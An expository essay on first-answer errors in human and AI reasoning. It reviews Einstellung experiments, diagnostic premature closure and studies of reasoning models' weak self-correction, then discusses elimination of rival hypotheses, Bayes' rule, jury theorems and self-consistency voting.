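# Testing rival answers against each other to catch first-answer errors in reasoning systems

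## What a first-answer error is and how often it persists

A first-answer error is a wrong final answer that results from keeping the first wrong answer, or the first wrong reading of the question, when a better one could have been found. Both people and AI models make these errors, and intelligence agencies, courts, scientific journals and AI researchers have devised procedures meant to prevent them. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a small case in *Clarification Is Not Correction*. A user asks an assistant to polish a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes the review is a board meeting and gives the draft strategic framing and an optimistic tone. In the next turn, the user says plainly that the memo is for an engineering postmortem and has to explain why a rollout failed. The assistant acknowledges this and adds root causes and mitigation steps, but it still presents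 the failure as a learning moment and leaves the operational details vague, as if the memo were for the board.

The assistant in this case misread the question and may have written a good board memo that nobody wanted. A wrong answer is the simpler form of the error. The solver understands the question but makes a mistake in the last line of a calculation, gets 103 instead of 113, and keeps 103. Rechecking the arithmetic can catch that mistake but not a misreading, because every line may follow correctly from the misread question.

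An error counts as a first-answer error only if a better answer was within the solver's reach. A student who has never studied calculus and gets an integral wrong has not made one, because thinking again would not have helped. To show that a first-answer error has occurred, an experimenter needs evidence that the same solver, or a very similar one, could have done better. That evidence might come from a control group that never saw the misleading first solution, or from presenting the same facts in a different order. Much of the ingenuity in the experiments below went into finding such a comparison.

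### Water jars, chess and diagnosis

Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from the German for a mental set: the first idea to come to mind, prompted by something familiar in the problem, keeps better ideas from occurring. A. S. Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with water jars. Participants had to measure out a target amount using three jars of known capacity, A, B and C. Luchins first gave them a series of problems that could all be solved by the same long method, filling B and then pouring off A once and C twice. He then gave them problems that also had a shorter solution. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20, the long method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does 23 − 3. Most participants kept using the long method. The final problem looked similar, but only the short method solved it, and many participants said it was insoluble. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set)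 Effect*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, notes that a control group given only the final problem solved it quickly.

Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, found that more practice strengthened the effect, although Luchins had believed that practice beyond the first problem made no difference. They gave 81 students between 0 and 40 practice problems. Without practice, 76% of students used the short method on both of the first two-solution problems. After one practice problem 22% did, and after ten nobody did. It took more practice before students began to fail the final problem, which had only one solution. Everyone with ten practice problems still solved it, compared with 75% after twenty and 43% after forty. These percentages are rough because each condition had only about fourteen students, but the trend is steep.

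Expertise does not remove the effect. Bilalić and colleagues gave strong chess players a position with two winning lines and asked for the shorter one. One line was a five-move "smothered mate", a pattern every good player knows, and the other was an unfamiliar mate in three. Half of the International Masters, 18% of the Masters and none of the Candidate Masters found the three-move mate. When the experimenters moved one piece so that the smothered mate no longer worked, all of the players found the three-move mate. By comparing these players with weaker ones who saw only the altered position, Bilalić and colleagues estimated that the familiar solution reduced performance by about three standard deviations of playing strength, a gap that leaves the weaker player almost no chance of winning a game.

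Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, recorded where chess players looked. After finding one solution, the players reported that they were searching for a better one, but their eyes kept returning to features of the position related to the first solution. This is a problem for any remedy that only asks a reasoner to look again, because these players believed they were already doing so.

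A first answer seems most likely to persist when it is good enough that nothing about it looks wrong. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tracked the eye movements of 17 experts and 17 club-level novices. When the familiar-looking move was decent but not the best, 8 of the 17 in each group chose it. When it was a blunder, every expert and most novices avoided it and gradually looked elsewhere.

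The corresponding failure in medicine is premature closure, which *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses* defines as choosing a final diagnosis before processing sufficient information. The paper also gives an estimate that physicians misdiagnose 10 to 15% of patients. Mark Graber and colleagues analysed 100 diagnostic errors in internal medicine. According to the summary in *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, cognitive factors played a part in three quarters of them, and premature closure was the most common cognitive cause. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, a prospective study, also ranks it among the three most common error types. A weakness of case reviews is that a reviewer who knows how a case ended can easily see when the physician should have kept looking.

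*Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, a randomized trial in a patient simulator, supplied the first answer by giving some participants a diagnosis in advance. Those given a wrong diagnosis were substantially likely to finish with a wrong one. Participants given any diagnosis, right or wrong, asked fewer history questions and seldom questioned the diagnosis they were given. Anchoring on an early impression sometimes only delays the correct diagnosis. In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, a pilot study with interns, anchoring was associated with slower diagnosis and premature closure, but the interns reached the correct diagnosis in 85% of sessions.

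### Reasoning models and their first candidates

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Because of this randomness, the same question can get different answers. Researchers call this process sampling, and each complete output a sample or a rollout. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers, often thousands of tokens, including checks and fresh starts ("wait", "alternatively"). Because each new token depends on the text before it, a mistake in the second line becomes part of the text the model uses to produce the third. Many researchers assumed that the checks and fresh starts would undo such mistakes.

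Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often reasoning models correct their wrong answers. They collected 3,427 rollouts from each of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems, and used another language model to mark each line that contained a candidate answer, meaning any answer produced before the final one. Human annotators judged about 94% of a sample of these marks correct. The researchers counted the text between one candidate and the next as a reflection. Over 90% of reflections confirmed the previous candidate, and the share that corrected a wrong one was mostly under 2%. The text after the first candidate made up 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

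The 90% figure exaggerates the models' resistance to correction, because most first candidates were right and didn't need changing. A better measure for first-answer errors is the share of wrong first candidates that a model later corrects. The accuracies that Kang and colleagues publish allow an estimate of this share, which is the gain in accuracy divided by the share of first candidates that were wrong. The estimate is a net rate, since reflection also changes some right answers to wrong ones.

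| Model | First candidate correct (%) | Final answer correct (%) | Wrong first candidates repaired, net (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3 | 65.1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5 | 64.4 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8 | 81.4 | 8 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8 | 81.2 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1 | 90.6 | 14 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3 | 82.4 | 15 |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 82.0 | 85.0 | 17 |
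| Qwen3-8B | 81.2 | 84.7 | 19 |

Roughly 80 to 90% of the wrong first candidates ended as wrong final answers. This count includes problems that were too hard for the model as well as true first-answer errors. The models also reflected less on harder problems, where reflection was most needed. Magistral-Small produced 9.3 candidates per problem on MATH-500, the easiest set, but fewer than 4 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), one of the hardest. In a few cases, the final answers were less accurate than the first ones. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 92.8% to 90.7% on the AMC, another school competition.

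A more recent paper, *FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), compared the first full solution in a rollout with the solutions that followed it. It tested five models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on the 2025 AIME and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *FoE* reports that later solutions corrected a wrong first solution in only about 1 to 8% of cases. Changes from right to wrong outnumbered changes from wrong to right for every model on both sets, and the smallest ratio was nearly two to one. The counts leave out cases in which both solutions were right, so they don't show how likely a right first answer is to be followed by a wrong one. The results also conflict with the small net gains in the table above, perhaps because the two teams compared different things. Kang and colleagues scored the model's final answer.

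Jiang and colleagues also inserted remarks into Qwen3-8B's reasoning to signal that it contained an error. When a remark came during the model's first solution, the model genuinely corrected the error 67.1% of the time. During later solutions, it changed the wording but kept the old logic in 64.2% of cases, and did not correct the error at all in another 31.1%.

Checking does seem to work on single steps within a chain of reasoning, before the model has reached an answer. In *ReasoningFlow (2026)*, when a model used such a check to make an explicit correction, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. The corrected steps were also more likely than the originals to feed into a correct final answer (20% against 5%).

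### When the first step is wrong

A wrong final answer that follows a wrong first answer was not necessarily caused by it, because a hard problem could produce both errors independently. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*. They drew 64 rollouts for each of 60 AIME problems from two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, and excluded the problems that a model always or never solved. They cut each rollout at the first "Alternatively", made the model answer from that opening alone, and recorded whether the answer was right. For the DeepSeek model, final accuracy was on average 40% lower when the opening led to a wrong answer, and the correlation between opening and final correctness was 0.60. The gap remained when they grouped the problems by difficulty (43% on hard ones, 33% on easy ones), so difficulty explains only part of it.

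The researchers then took a model's own correct write-up, deleted the statement of the final answer, and gave the rest back to the model as the opening of a new chain of working. They left one version intact and changed the result by 1 or 10 in the other, so that a derivation could run correctly down to m = 100 and n = 13 and then give m + n as 103. The DeepSeek model reached the right answer 94.8% of the time from the intact opening and 28.5% from the altered one, while Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 37.0%. This is a very clean example of a first-answer error, because the altered opening still contained everything needed to reach the right answer with one addition.

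More natural mistakes do less harm. Liao and colleagues gave eight openly available models 53 problems, each with a flawed opening written by a DeepSeek model. Seven of the models scored 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points lower than when they started from scratch. The eighth, Qwen3-235B-A22B, had the best score of the group and showed no drop. Three closed models (o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) did not follow this pattern, but their interfaces do not let researchers insert text into a model's reasoning. The flawed opening went in the user's message instead, where a model may treat it as someone else's.

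Lin and colleagues tested the misreading form by varying only the order of information. They wrote short dialogues about writing, planning and coding tasks in which one turn was ambiguous and another settled what the user meant. When the clarified version came first, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 50.0% of tasks; when the ambiguous version came first, on 42.8%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash the figures were 55.4 and 45.7%. Coding suffered most, with a success rate of 24.4% against 69.3% for writing, and about twice as much residue of the discarded reading. One can revise the tone of a memo locally, whereas an early assumption about a program spreads into its interfaces and data structures. In a small follow-up, an instruction to discard earlier assumptions and rebuild from the clarified request raised success from 17.5 to 27.5%. (An experiment on holding several readings in mind at once had mixed results.)

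Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out other effects of position, such as recency bias, although a preference for the latest turn should have helped when the clarification came last. Another limitation is that Gemini 2.5 Pro graded all the answers, including its own.

The models behind these results, from Kang and colleagues onward, all date from 2025, and most are small enough for a university group to run. Stronger models may well keep fewer wrong answers, as the result for Qwen3-235B-A22B suggests. But size alone does not solve the problem, since DeepSeek-R1-0528, with 685 billion parameters, corrected only about one in seven of its wrong first candidates.

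### Coverage and selection

An obvious response to all this is to produce more candidates. Whether that helps depends on two quantities. Coverage is the share of questions for which at least one candidate is correct. Selection is the choice of a final answer from among the candidates, and its success rate counts only the questions where a correct candidate exists. If the final answer always comes from the candidates, then

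final accuracy = coverage × selection rate.

Researchers usually estimate coverage by repeated sampling and call it pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent samples is correct. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula. If c of the n samples drawn for a question are correct, the estimate for that question is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n are all wrong. For example, if two of ten samples are correct, five picked at random include a correct one with probability 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. Averaging these estimates over questions gives coverage.

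Suppose a model's first answer is right on 65 out of 100 questions. Generating ten candidates per question raises coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct candidate, to 90 out of 100. If the selection method picks a correct candidate on only 70% of those 90 questions, final accuracy is 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63, which is worse than keeping the first answer. Selection would have to succeed on about 72% of them (0.65 divided by 0.90) to break even.

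Of the 35 original mistakes, 25 were first-answer errors, meaning that the pool contained a correct answer. For the other 10, the pool contained no correct answer, so no judge, vote or critic choosing from it could have helped. This can happen when the candidates share a misreading, such as when all ten take "review" to mean a board meeting. Nguyen and colleagues study cases in which further training can make a single sample more likely to be right while reducing coverage over many samples.

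There are five main views on what protects a reasoner from first-answer errors. The first, used in intelligence analysis, is that the reasoner should write down rival hypotheses, try to eliminate them, and keep whichever the evidence doesn't rule out. The second is that the reasoner should collect many answers from sources that have had no contact with each other and take the most frequent. The third is that opposing advocates should argue before a judge, because each side then has a motive to expose the other's mistakes. The fourth, which underlies peer review and red teams, is that an independent critic should attack a proposed answer, even if the critic has no better one. The fifth is that effort should go into better first answers and into outside tests that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as running the code or checking the proof.

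## The case for eliminating rival hypotheses

Most evidence fits several explanations, so a reasoner with a single hypothesis can easily find support for it. The assistant in the memo example took "tomorrow's review" to mean a board meeting, and it could have cited the deadline and the request for polish as confirmation, though both fit an engineering postmortem just as well. Once the two readings are written side by side, the assistant has to look for something that would appear in only one kind of memo, such as a timeline of the failure. Defenders of this view think a list of rivals helps mainly by changing what the reasoner looks for.

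### Chamberlin and Platt

The geologist T. C. Chamberlin made the argument in an 1889 lecture, which *Science* printed the next year as *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*. He blamed bad theories on a kind of parental love. Once an investigator has an original explanation that seems satisfactory, "affection for his intellectual child springs into existence". The investigator then magnifies the facts that fit, neglects the others, and forces facts and theory to agree. The premature explanation becomes a tentative theory, then an adopted one, and finally a "ruling theory" that directs the whole inquiry. The investigator may feel careful throughout because he still calls the theory tentative. Similarly, the chess players whose eye movements Bilalić and colleagues tracked believed they were still searching.

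Scientists had already tried two ways to avoid becoming attached to a theory. The first was to stop theorising and only gather facts, which Chamberlin thought made research lifeless. The second was the "working hypothesis", a single explanation used only to guide which facts to collect. Chamberlin thought this was clearly better, but saw that people could grow as fond of a hypothesis as of a theory. He proposed that investigators develop every tenable explanation from the start, so that they wouldn't favour any one of them. He also expected this to make their work more thorough, because each hypothesis suggests its own tests.

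Chamberlin's main example was the origin of the Great Lakes. Some geologists held that the basins were old river valleys with blocked outlets, others that glaciers had dug them, and others that the earth's crust had sagged. Chamberlin thought that all three had played a part and that the real problem was to measure how much each had contributed. The rival hypotheses could therefore all be partly right, whereas most later versions of the method assume that exactly one is true.

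Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, turned Chamberlin's advice into a routine. Platt, a biophysicist, wanted to know why molecular biology and high-energy physics were advancing so much faster than other sciences, and he credited a habit of work with three steps:

1. Devise alternative hypotheses.
2. Devise a crucial experiment whose possible outcomes will each exclude one or more of them, as nearly as possible.
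3. Carry out the experiment so as to get a clean result.

The scientist then divides whatever survives into finer hypotheses and starts again. One of Platt's examples is the structure of benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms. Chemists should find five versions of the molecule with two substituted atoms if the bonds around the ring alternated between two kinds, but three if the bonds were all equivalent. They found three, which settled the matter decades before X-rays could confirm the structure.

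Platt's case for the method is largely about speed. If each experiment rules out half of the remaining hypotheses, five experiments will reduce 32 hypotheses to one, while experiments whose results fit all 32 will eliminate none, however many are run. He suggested that scientists ask what experiment could disprove a given theory, and what hypothesis a given experiment disproves. He also thought that Chamberlin's approach made disproof less painful, because when each scientist holds several hypotheses, the contest is between ideas rather than colleagues.

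Neither essay tests its advice. Chamberlin appealed to the experience of fellow naturalists, and Platt to a series of successes from Pasteur to the double helix. A list of successes can't show how many laboratories worked the same way and failed, and later critics accused Platt of idealising his favourite fields. Platt himself conceded that those fields advanced quickly partly because of their subject matter. Accelerator time, for instance, cost so much that physicists had to argue over every experiment in advance.

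### Heuer's eight steps

Intelligence analysts can seldom run a crucial experiment. They have to work with whatever reports arrive, some of which an opponent may have planted. Richards Heuer adapted the idea for them in articles he wrote for internal CIA use between 1978 and 1986 and later collected as a book, *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). In its eighth chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he writes that most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right, check whether the evidence supports it, and stop if it does. He calls this "satisficing", a borrowed term for choosing the first solution that seems good enough, and proposes an eight-step alternative.

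1. List the possible hypotheses. A group of analysts with different backgrounds should put every possibility on the table before anyone judges them.
2. List the significant evidence and arguments. These include the analyst's own assumptions, and also things that ought to have happened under some hypothesis but haven't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with, inconsistent with or irrelevant to each hypothesis.
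4. Refine the matrix. Reword, add or merge hypotheses, and move evidence that doesn't help to choose between them to a separate list.
5. Go down each column and try to disprove the hypothesis at its head. The one with the fewest marks against it is probably the most likely.
6. Find the few items on which the conclusion depends, and consider what would follow if they were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the less likely ones.
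8. Name in advance the future events that would suggest the conclusion is mistaken.

Heuer thought the third step was the most important and the least natural. Analysts tend to take one hypothesis and go through all the evidence for it. Working across the rows of the matrix makes them ask whether each fact would also be there if they were wrong. In his sample matrix, which uses invented evidence, Heuer considers whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. He gives a public statement by Saddam Hussein the same mark in every column, because Saddam might say one thing and do another. Longer or more frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are more useful, because they are more likely if Iraq is planning to retaliate. Such evidence is diagnostic, meaning it is more probable under one hypothesis than another.

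In the fifth step, Heuer told analysts to give little weight to the pluses, which mark facts that agree with a hypothesis. Even many such facts may also fit its rivals, but one solid fact that contradicts the hypothesis may be enough to reject it.

Heuer also distinguished hypotheses disproved by the evidence from those that merely lack support. In 1998 India tested nuclear weapons after the US intelligence community had reported no indication that it would do so in the near term. If India was preparing in secret, it would have given few signs, so their absence was weak evidence against a test. He argued that an analyst using the matrix would have listed secret preparation as a hypothesis and then asked whether the United States could expect to see any sign of it.

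### Bayes' rule

Probability theory gives an exact account of what diagnostic evidence does. The likelihood of a piece of evidence under a hypothesis is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and evidence E, Bayes' rule in odds form is

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)].

The left side is the odds between the two hypotheses after the evidence. The first bracket is the odds before the evidence, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

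Suppose an assistant considers three readings of "tomorrow's review" and assigns a probability of 0.6 to a board meeting, 0.3 to an engineering postmortem and 0.1 to a compliance audit. It first notes that the user wants polished prose, which is equally likely under all three. It then finds that the draft contains a minute-by-minute timeline of the failure, which is improbable in a board memo.

| | Board meeting | Postmortem | Audit |
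|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood of the request for polish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Probability after the request | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood of the timeline | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Probability × likelihood | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Probability after the timeline | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The products in the fifth row add up to 0.30, and dividing each by that total gives the last row. In odds form, the board meeting started at 2 to 1 over the postmortem. The timeline is six times as likely under the postmortem reading as under the board meeting reading, a likelihood ratio of 1 to 6, so the odds become 1 to 3. The postmortem is still three times as probable as the audit, because the timeline is equally likely under both readings. The assistant should now look for evidence that distinguishes those two.

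The CIA sponsored research on using this rule directly. According to *Bayes Theorem for Analysis*, an article by an analyst who took part, participants applied the odds form as their "diagnostic rule". *Theorem for Prediction*, another CIA article, describes University of Michigan experiments in which people followed a developing scenario with six possible outcomes, five different wars and peace. For each new event, they judged how much likelier it was under each war than under peace. Their final conclusions moved less from where they had started than their own ratios implied. They could judge single pieces of evidence but combined them poorly, which is one reason to do the arithmetic on paper.

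If the reasoner keeps collecting diagnostic evidence, elimination should eventually succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* sets out a theorem that the probabilities of false hypotheses will very probably approach zero as evidence accumulates. However, the theorem concerns the long run, and an analyst may have only a dozen reports and limited time.

### Where counting departs from Bayes

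Heuer's fourth step agrees with Bayes' rule when the evidence is equally likely under every hypothesis, since such evidence cancels out. The count of minuses in the fifth step agrees less well. In the memo example, the timeline counts as one minus against the board meeting and none against the other two readings. The count therefore leaves the postmortem and the audit tied, while under Bayes' rule the postmortem is three times as probable as the audit. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) point out in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* that the count diverges from Bayes' rule when some hypotheses start out much more probable than others.

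The count also ignores how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) give an example in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* with five items of evidence, each rated from 2 (highly consistent) to −2 (highly inconsistent). Hypothesis A has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and hypothesis B has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. Only negative ratings count, so B wins by −1 to −2, although A predicted four of the five items very well and B predicted hardly anything. The same paper reports that analysts using the method judged slightly less accurately than colleagues who didn't.

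Whether B should lose depends on what the ratings mean. Suppose ratings from 2 down to −2 mean likelihoods of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the items are independent, and the hypotheses are equally probable at the start. Multiplying the likelihoods gives about 0.066 for A and 0.026 for B, so A is two and a half times as probable. But if "highly inconsistent" means a likelihood of 0.01, A's product falls to 0.0066 and B is about four times as probable. Counting minuses therefore works well when the contrary evidence is nearly impossible under a hypothesis, but badly when it is only surprising.

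Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper argued that evidence can refute a scientific law but never prove it, and a single black swan does refute "all swans are white". But a claim such as "Iran is developing a nuclear weapon" concerns one particular case, and a single contrary report will rarely refute it. The count can even favour the sort of theory Platt most disliked, one that never gets a minus because it is too vague for any result to contradict. Under Bayes' rule, that vagueness counts against it, because a hypothesis that allows for everything can't give a high probability to what actually happened.

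Another complaint is that the instructions leave too much open. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, note that the method doesn't define "consistent". One analyst may take it to mean the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, another the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, and a third a general sense that the two match. The method also doesn't explain how to handle overlapping evidence, so two reports that trace back to the same informant can count twice against a hypothesis.

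Heuer anticipated some of these criticisms in his chapter. He calls the order produced by the minuses "only a rough ranking", since some evidence matters more than other evidence, and insists that the analyst, not the matrix, makes the decision. He also suggests that analysts may put numbers in the cells by asking how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, which is the likelihood in Bayes' rule. A defender can fairly say that the criticisms apply to a crude scoring rule and not to the matrix itself.

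I find this reply only partly successful.

 

Once the cells hold likelihoods, the analyst can multiply them instead of counting minuses. Heuer advises anyone who disagrees with the matrix's result to add the missing factors until it reflects their best judgment. That is sensible if they know something they forgot to list, but an analyst attached to a first answer could use the same step to restore it.

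### Choosing experiments on which hypotheses disagree

A system that can run experiments can generate diagnostic evidence instead of waiting for it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes an early case, the robot scientist Adam, which studied yeast genetics. Adam stored competing hypotheses as logical statements, selected experiments to discriminate among them, ran those experiments with laboratory robotics and revised the hypotheses' probabilities.

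*LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to supply the hypotheses, which its system tests in a loop. A small model proposes many candidate mechanisms, and the system groups them into families and keeps sampling until the mix of families stabilizes. A larger model then selects a main hypothesis and alternatives, and suggests where to look for differences between them. While confidence in the leading hypothesis is low, the system picks the experiment on which the candidates' predictions differ most. It then fits every candidate to the enlarged data and refits on random resamples to check that the result is stable. Once confidence is high enough, it switches to experiments that refine the details of the leading hypothesis.

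Disagreement between hypotheses is a good guide to which experiment to run. Suppose a reaction's rate is 2S under one hypothesis, where S is the concentration of an ingredient, and 20S / (10 + S), which levels off as S increases, under another. At S = 0.1 the predictions are 0.200 and 0.198, so an experiment there would be almost useless for telling them apart. One measurement at S = 10 could decide between them, because the predictions there are 20 and 10.

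Kabra and colleagues tested the system on three sets of simulated problems with a limited number of experiments. The larger of its two models was GPT-4o-mini, which is old and fairly weak. On NewtonBench, which consists of altered laws of physics, the system recovered the correct form of the law in 67.6% of cases. PySR, a standard program for fitting equations to data, did so in only 24.1%, even though its equations were numerically accurate in 74.5% of cases. Evidently, many wrong laws fitted the data well, which is the problem that eliminating rivals is meant to address. On 45 problems about which genes switch others on or off, the system recovered the whole network in 31.1% of cases, compared with 6.7% for the best alternative.

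The third set, on enzyme reactions, gives weaker support. LLM-AutoSciLab found the correct form of the law in 35.1% of cases, and the best alternative, a Bayesian method for designing experiments, found it in 31.6%. But the published percentages imply that the Bayesian method was tested on only 38 of the 57 problems, including three of the 21 hard ones. On the same mix of problems, LLM-AutoSciLab would have scored about 32%, which is no real lead, although it would still be ahead on numerical accuracy.

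The best evidence for the idea itself comes from a test in which Kabra and colleagues stopped the system from choosing experiments by disagreement and left the rest of it unchanged. Performance fell substantially on all three sets. They also estimate that the strongest rival methods that choose their own experiments would need 2.3 to 4.6 times as many experiments to match the full system. All of these experiments were simulations, and the system's measurements had no noise, so a single result could eliminate a hypothesis outright, as in Platt's examples. A real laboratory would often have to repeat a measurement before rejecting a hypothesis.

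### Hypotheses that nobody lists

Defenders of elimination accept that it cannot select a hypothesis nobody listed. Heuer makes this point in the first step of his method and adds that, according to psychological research, people are rather poor at thinking of all the possibilities. In the previous section's terms, the list limits coverage, and careful elimination can improve only selection.

Bayes' rule does not automatically reveal when the list of hypotheses is incomplete. In the memo example, suppose the likelihoods of the timeline had been 0.001, 0.006 and 0.006 instead of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6. The final probabilities would still be 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, even though the evidence was very improbable under all three readings. The only sign of a problem would be the total before rescaling, which would drop from 0.30 to 0.003. A reasoner can add "something else" to the list, but it is hard to say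 how probable any evidence would be under a hypothesis with no content.

A list of hypotheses can also omit the truth by treating partial causes as rivals. Chamberlin explained the Great Lakes by a combination of rivers, glaciers and a sagging crust. A geologist who listed these as three mutually exclusive explanations would leave out Chamberlin's answer.

To avoid missing hypotheses, Heuer recommends gathering people with different backgrounds, while LLM-AutoSciLab keeps sampling until new kinds of hypothesis stop appearing. On NewtonBench, which deliberately alters textbook laws, Kabra and colleagues found that the model drifted towards the familiar versions without steps to keep its hypotheses diverse and stable. But new kinds of hypothesis can also stop appearing because the model can't generate any more, and in that case longer sampling won't supply the missing explanations.

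## The case for many independent answers

Elimination works only if somebody lists the right hypothesis and finds evidence that distinguishes it from the others. Supporters of voting think a reasoner can often skip both steps. They put the same question to many people, or to one model many times, without letting any answer influence another, and take the most common one. If one attempt contains an error in the last line of a calculation, most of the others probably won't contain the same error.

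### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the mathematical argument in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes it for a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote. The argument assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that the voters are independent, meaning that whether one is right has no bearing on the chance that another is. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

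Suppose five voters are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are, which has probability

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or which four of the five voters are right. Voting raises accuracy from 60% to 68%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, swapping 0.6 and 0.4 in the sum gives 0.317, so voting lowers accuracy from 40% to 32%. With 101 voters, accuracy rises to about 98% in the first case and falls to about 2% in the second.

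A vote favors whichever answer the reasoner is most likely to give, so it can correct a wrong first answer only when the reasoner's most likely answer is right. If a model drops a term in one attempt out of five, a vote will nearly always correct the mistake. But if it misreads the question in three attempts out of five, a large vote will almost always return the misreading, making the error more likely than it would be in a single attempt.

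Repeated samples from a language model are independent in one sense, because each is a fresh random draw given the question. But the chance of being right varies from question to question. The encyclopedia describes the same difficulty for juries, which may be right in most cases but wrong in most of those where a lying witness seems honest. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and is right 70% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest, or 60% overall. A majority vote of five samples raises its accuracy to about 67%, close to Condorcet's figure. But no number of samples will raise it past 75%, because on the remaining quarter of the questions, more samples make the majority more likely to be wrong.

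### More than two possible answers

When there are many possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, proved that if each independent voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any other single option, the correct option is the most likely to get the most votes, and its chance of winning approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. In one of their examples, each voter chooses among five options, with a 35% chance of picking the right one, a 20% chance of picking one particular wrong option, and a 15% chance of picking each of the other three. The right option wins outright 51% of the time with 11 voters, 88% with 51, and 97% with 101.

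The size of the correct answer's lead matters a great deal. List and Goodin considered voters who each had a 34% chance of choosing the correct option and a 33% chance of choosing each of two rivals. Counting ties as failures, 11 voters picked the correct option only 27% of the time, less often than a single voter would. With 1,001 voters, this rose only to 49%.

Arithmetic problems suit this kind of vote because different errors tend to produce different numbers, while correct derivations all produce the same one. A shared misreading is more dangerous because it leads to the same wrong number each time.

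### Self-consistency

Researchers call the vote self-consistency when all the answers come from one model. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced it at a time when the usual practice was greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step and so gives one fixed answer. Their method has three steps:

1. Prompt the model with a few worked examples, so that it writes out its reasoning before answering.
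2. Sample many separate lines of reasoning for the same question. Most of their experiments used 40.
3. Read off the final answer from each, ignore the reasoning, and return the most frequent answer.

In one example, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40, leaving out the second stop. One sampled line of reasoning computed 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25. The vote counts both samples toward 25. Because each sample starts from the question alone, none of them builds on the mistaken 40.

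On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, self-consistency raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. The gain equals 41% of the problems the model had got wrong, whereas reflection repaired 7 to 19% of wrong first candidates in Kang and colleagues' data. The comparison is loose because the models and problems differ and self-consistency's 40 samples take far more compute than one. Wang and colleagues found that five or ten samples usually gave most of the benefit.

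The gains were smaller elsewhere. PaLM's score on a set of commonsense questions rose from 79.0% to 80.7%. A much weaker model, UL2-20B, scored zero at joining the last letters of four words, with or without voting.

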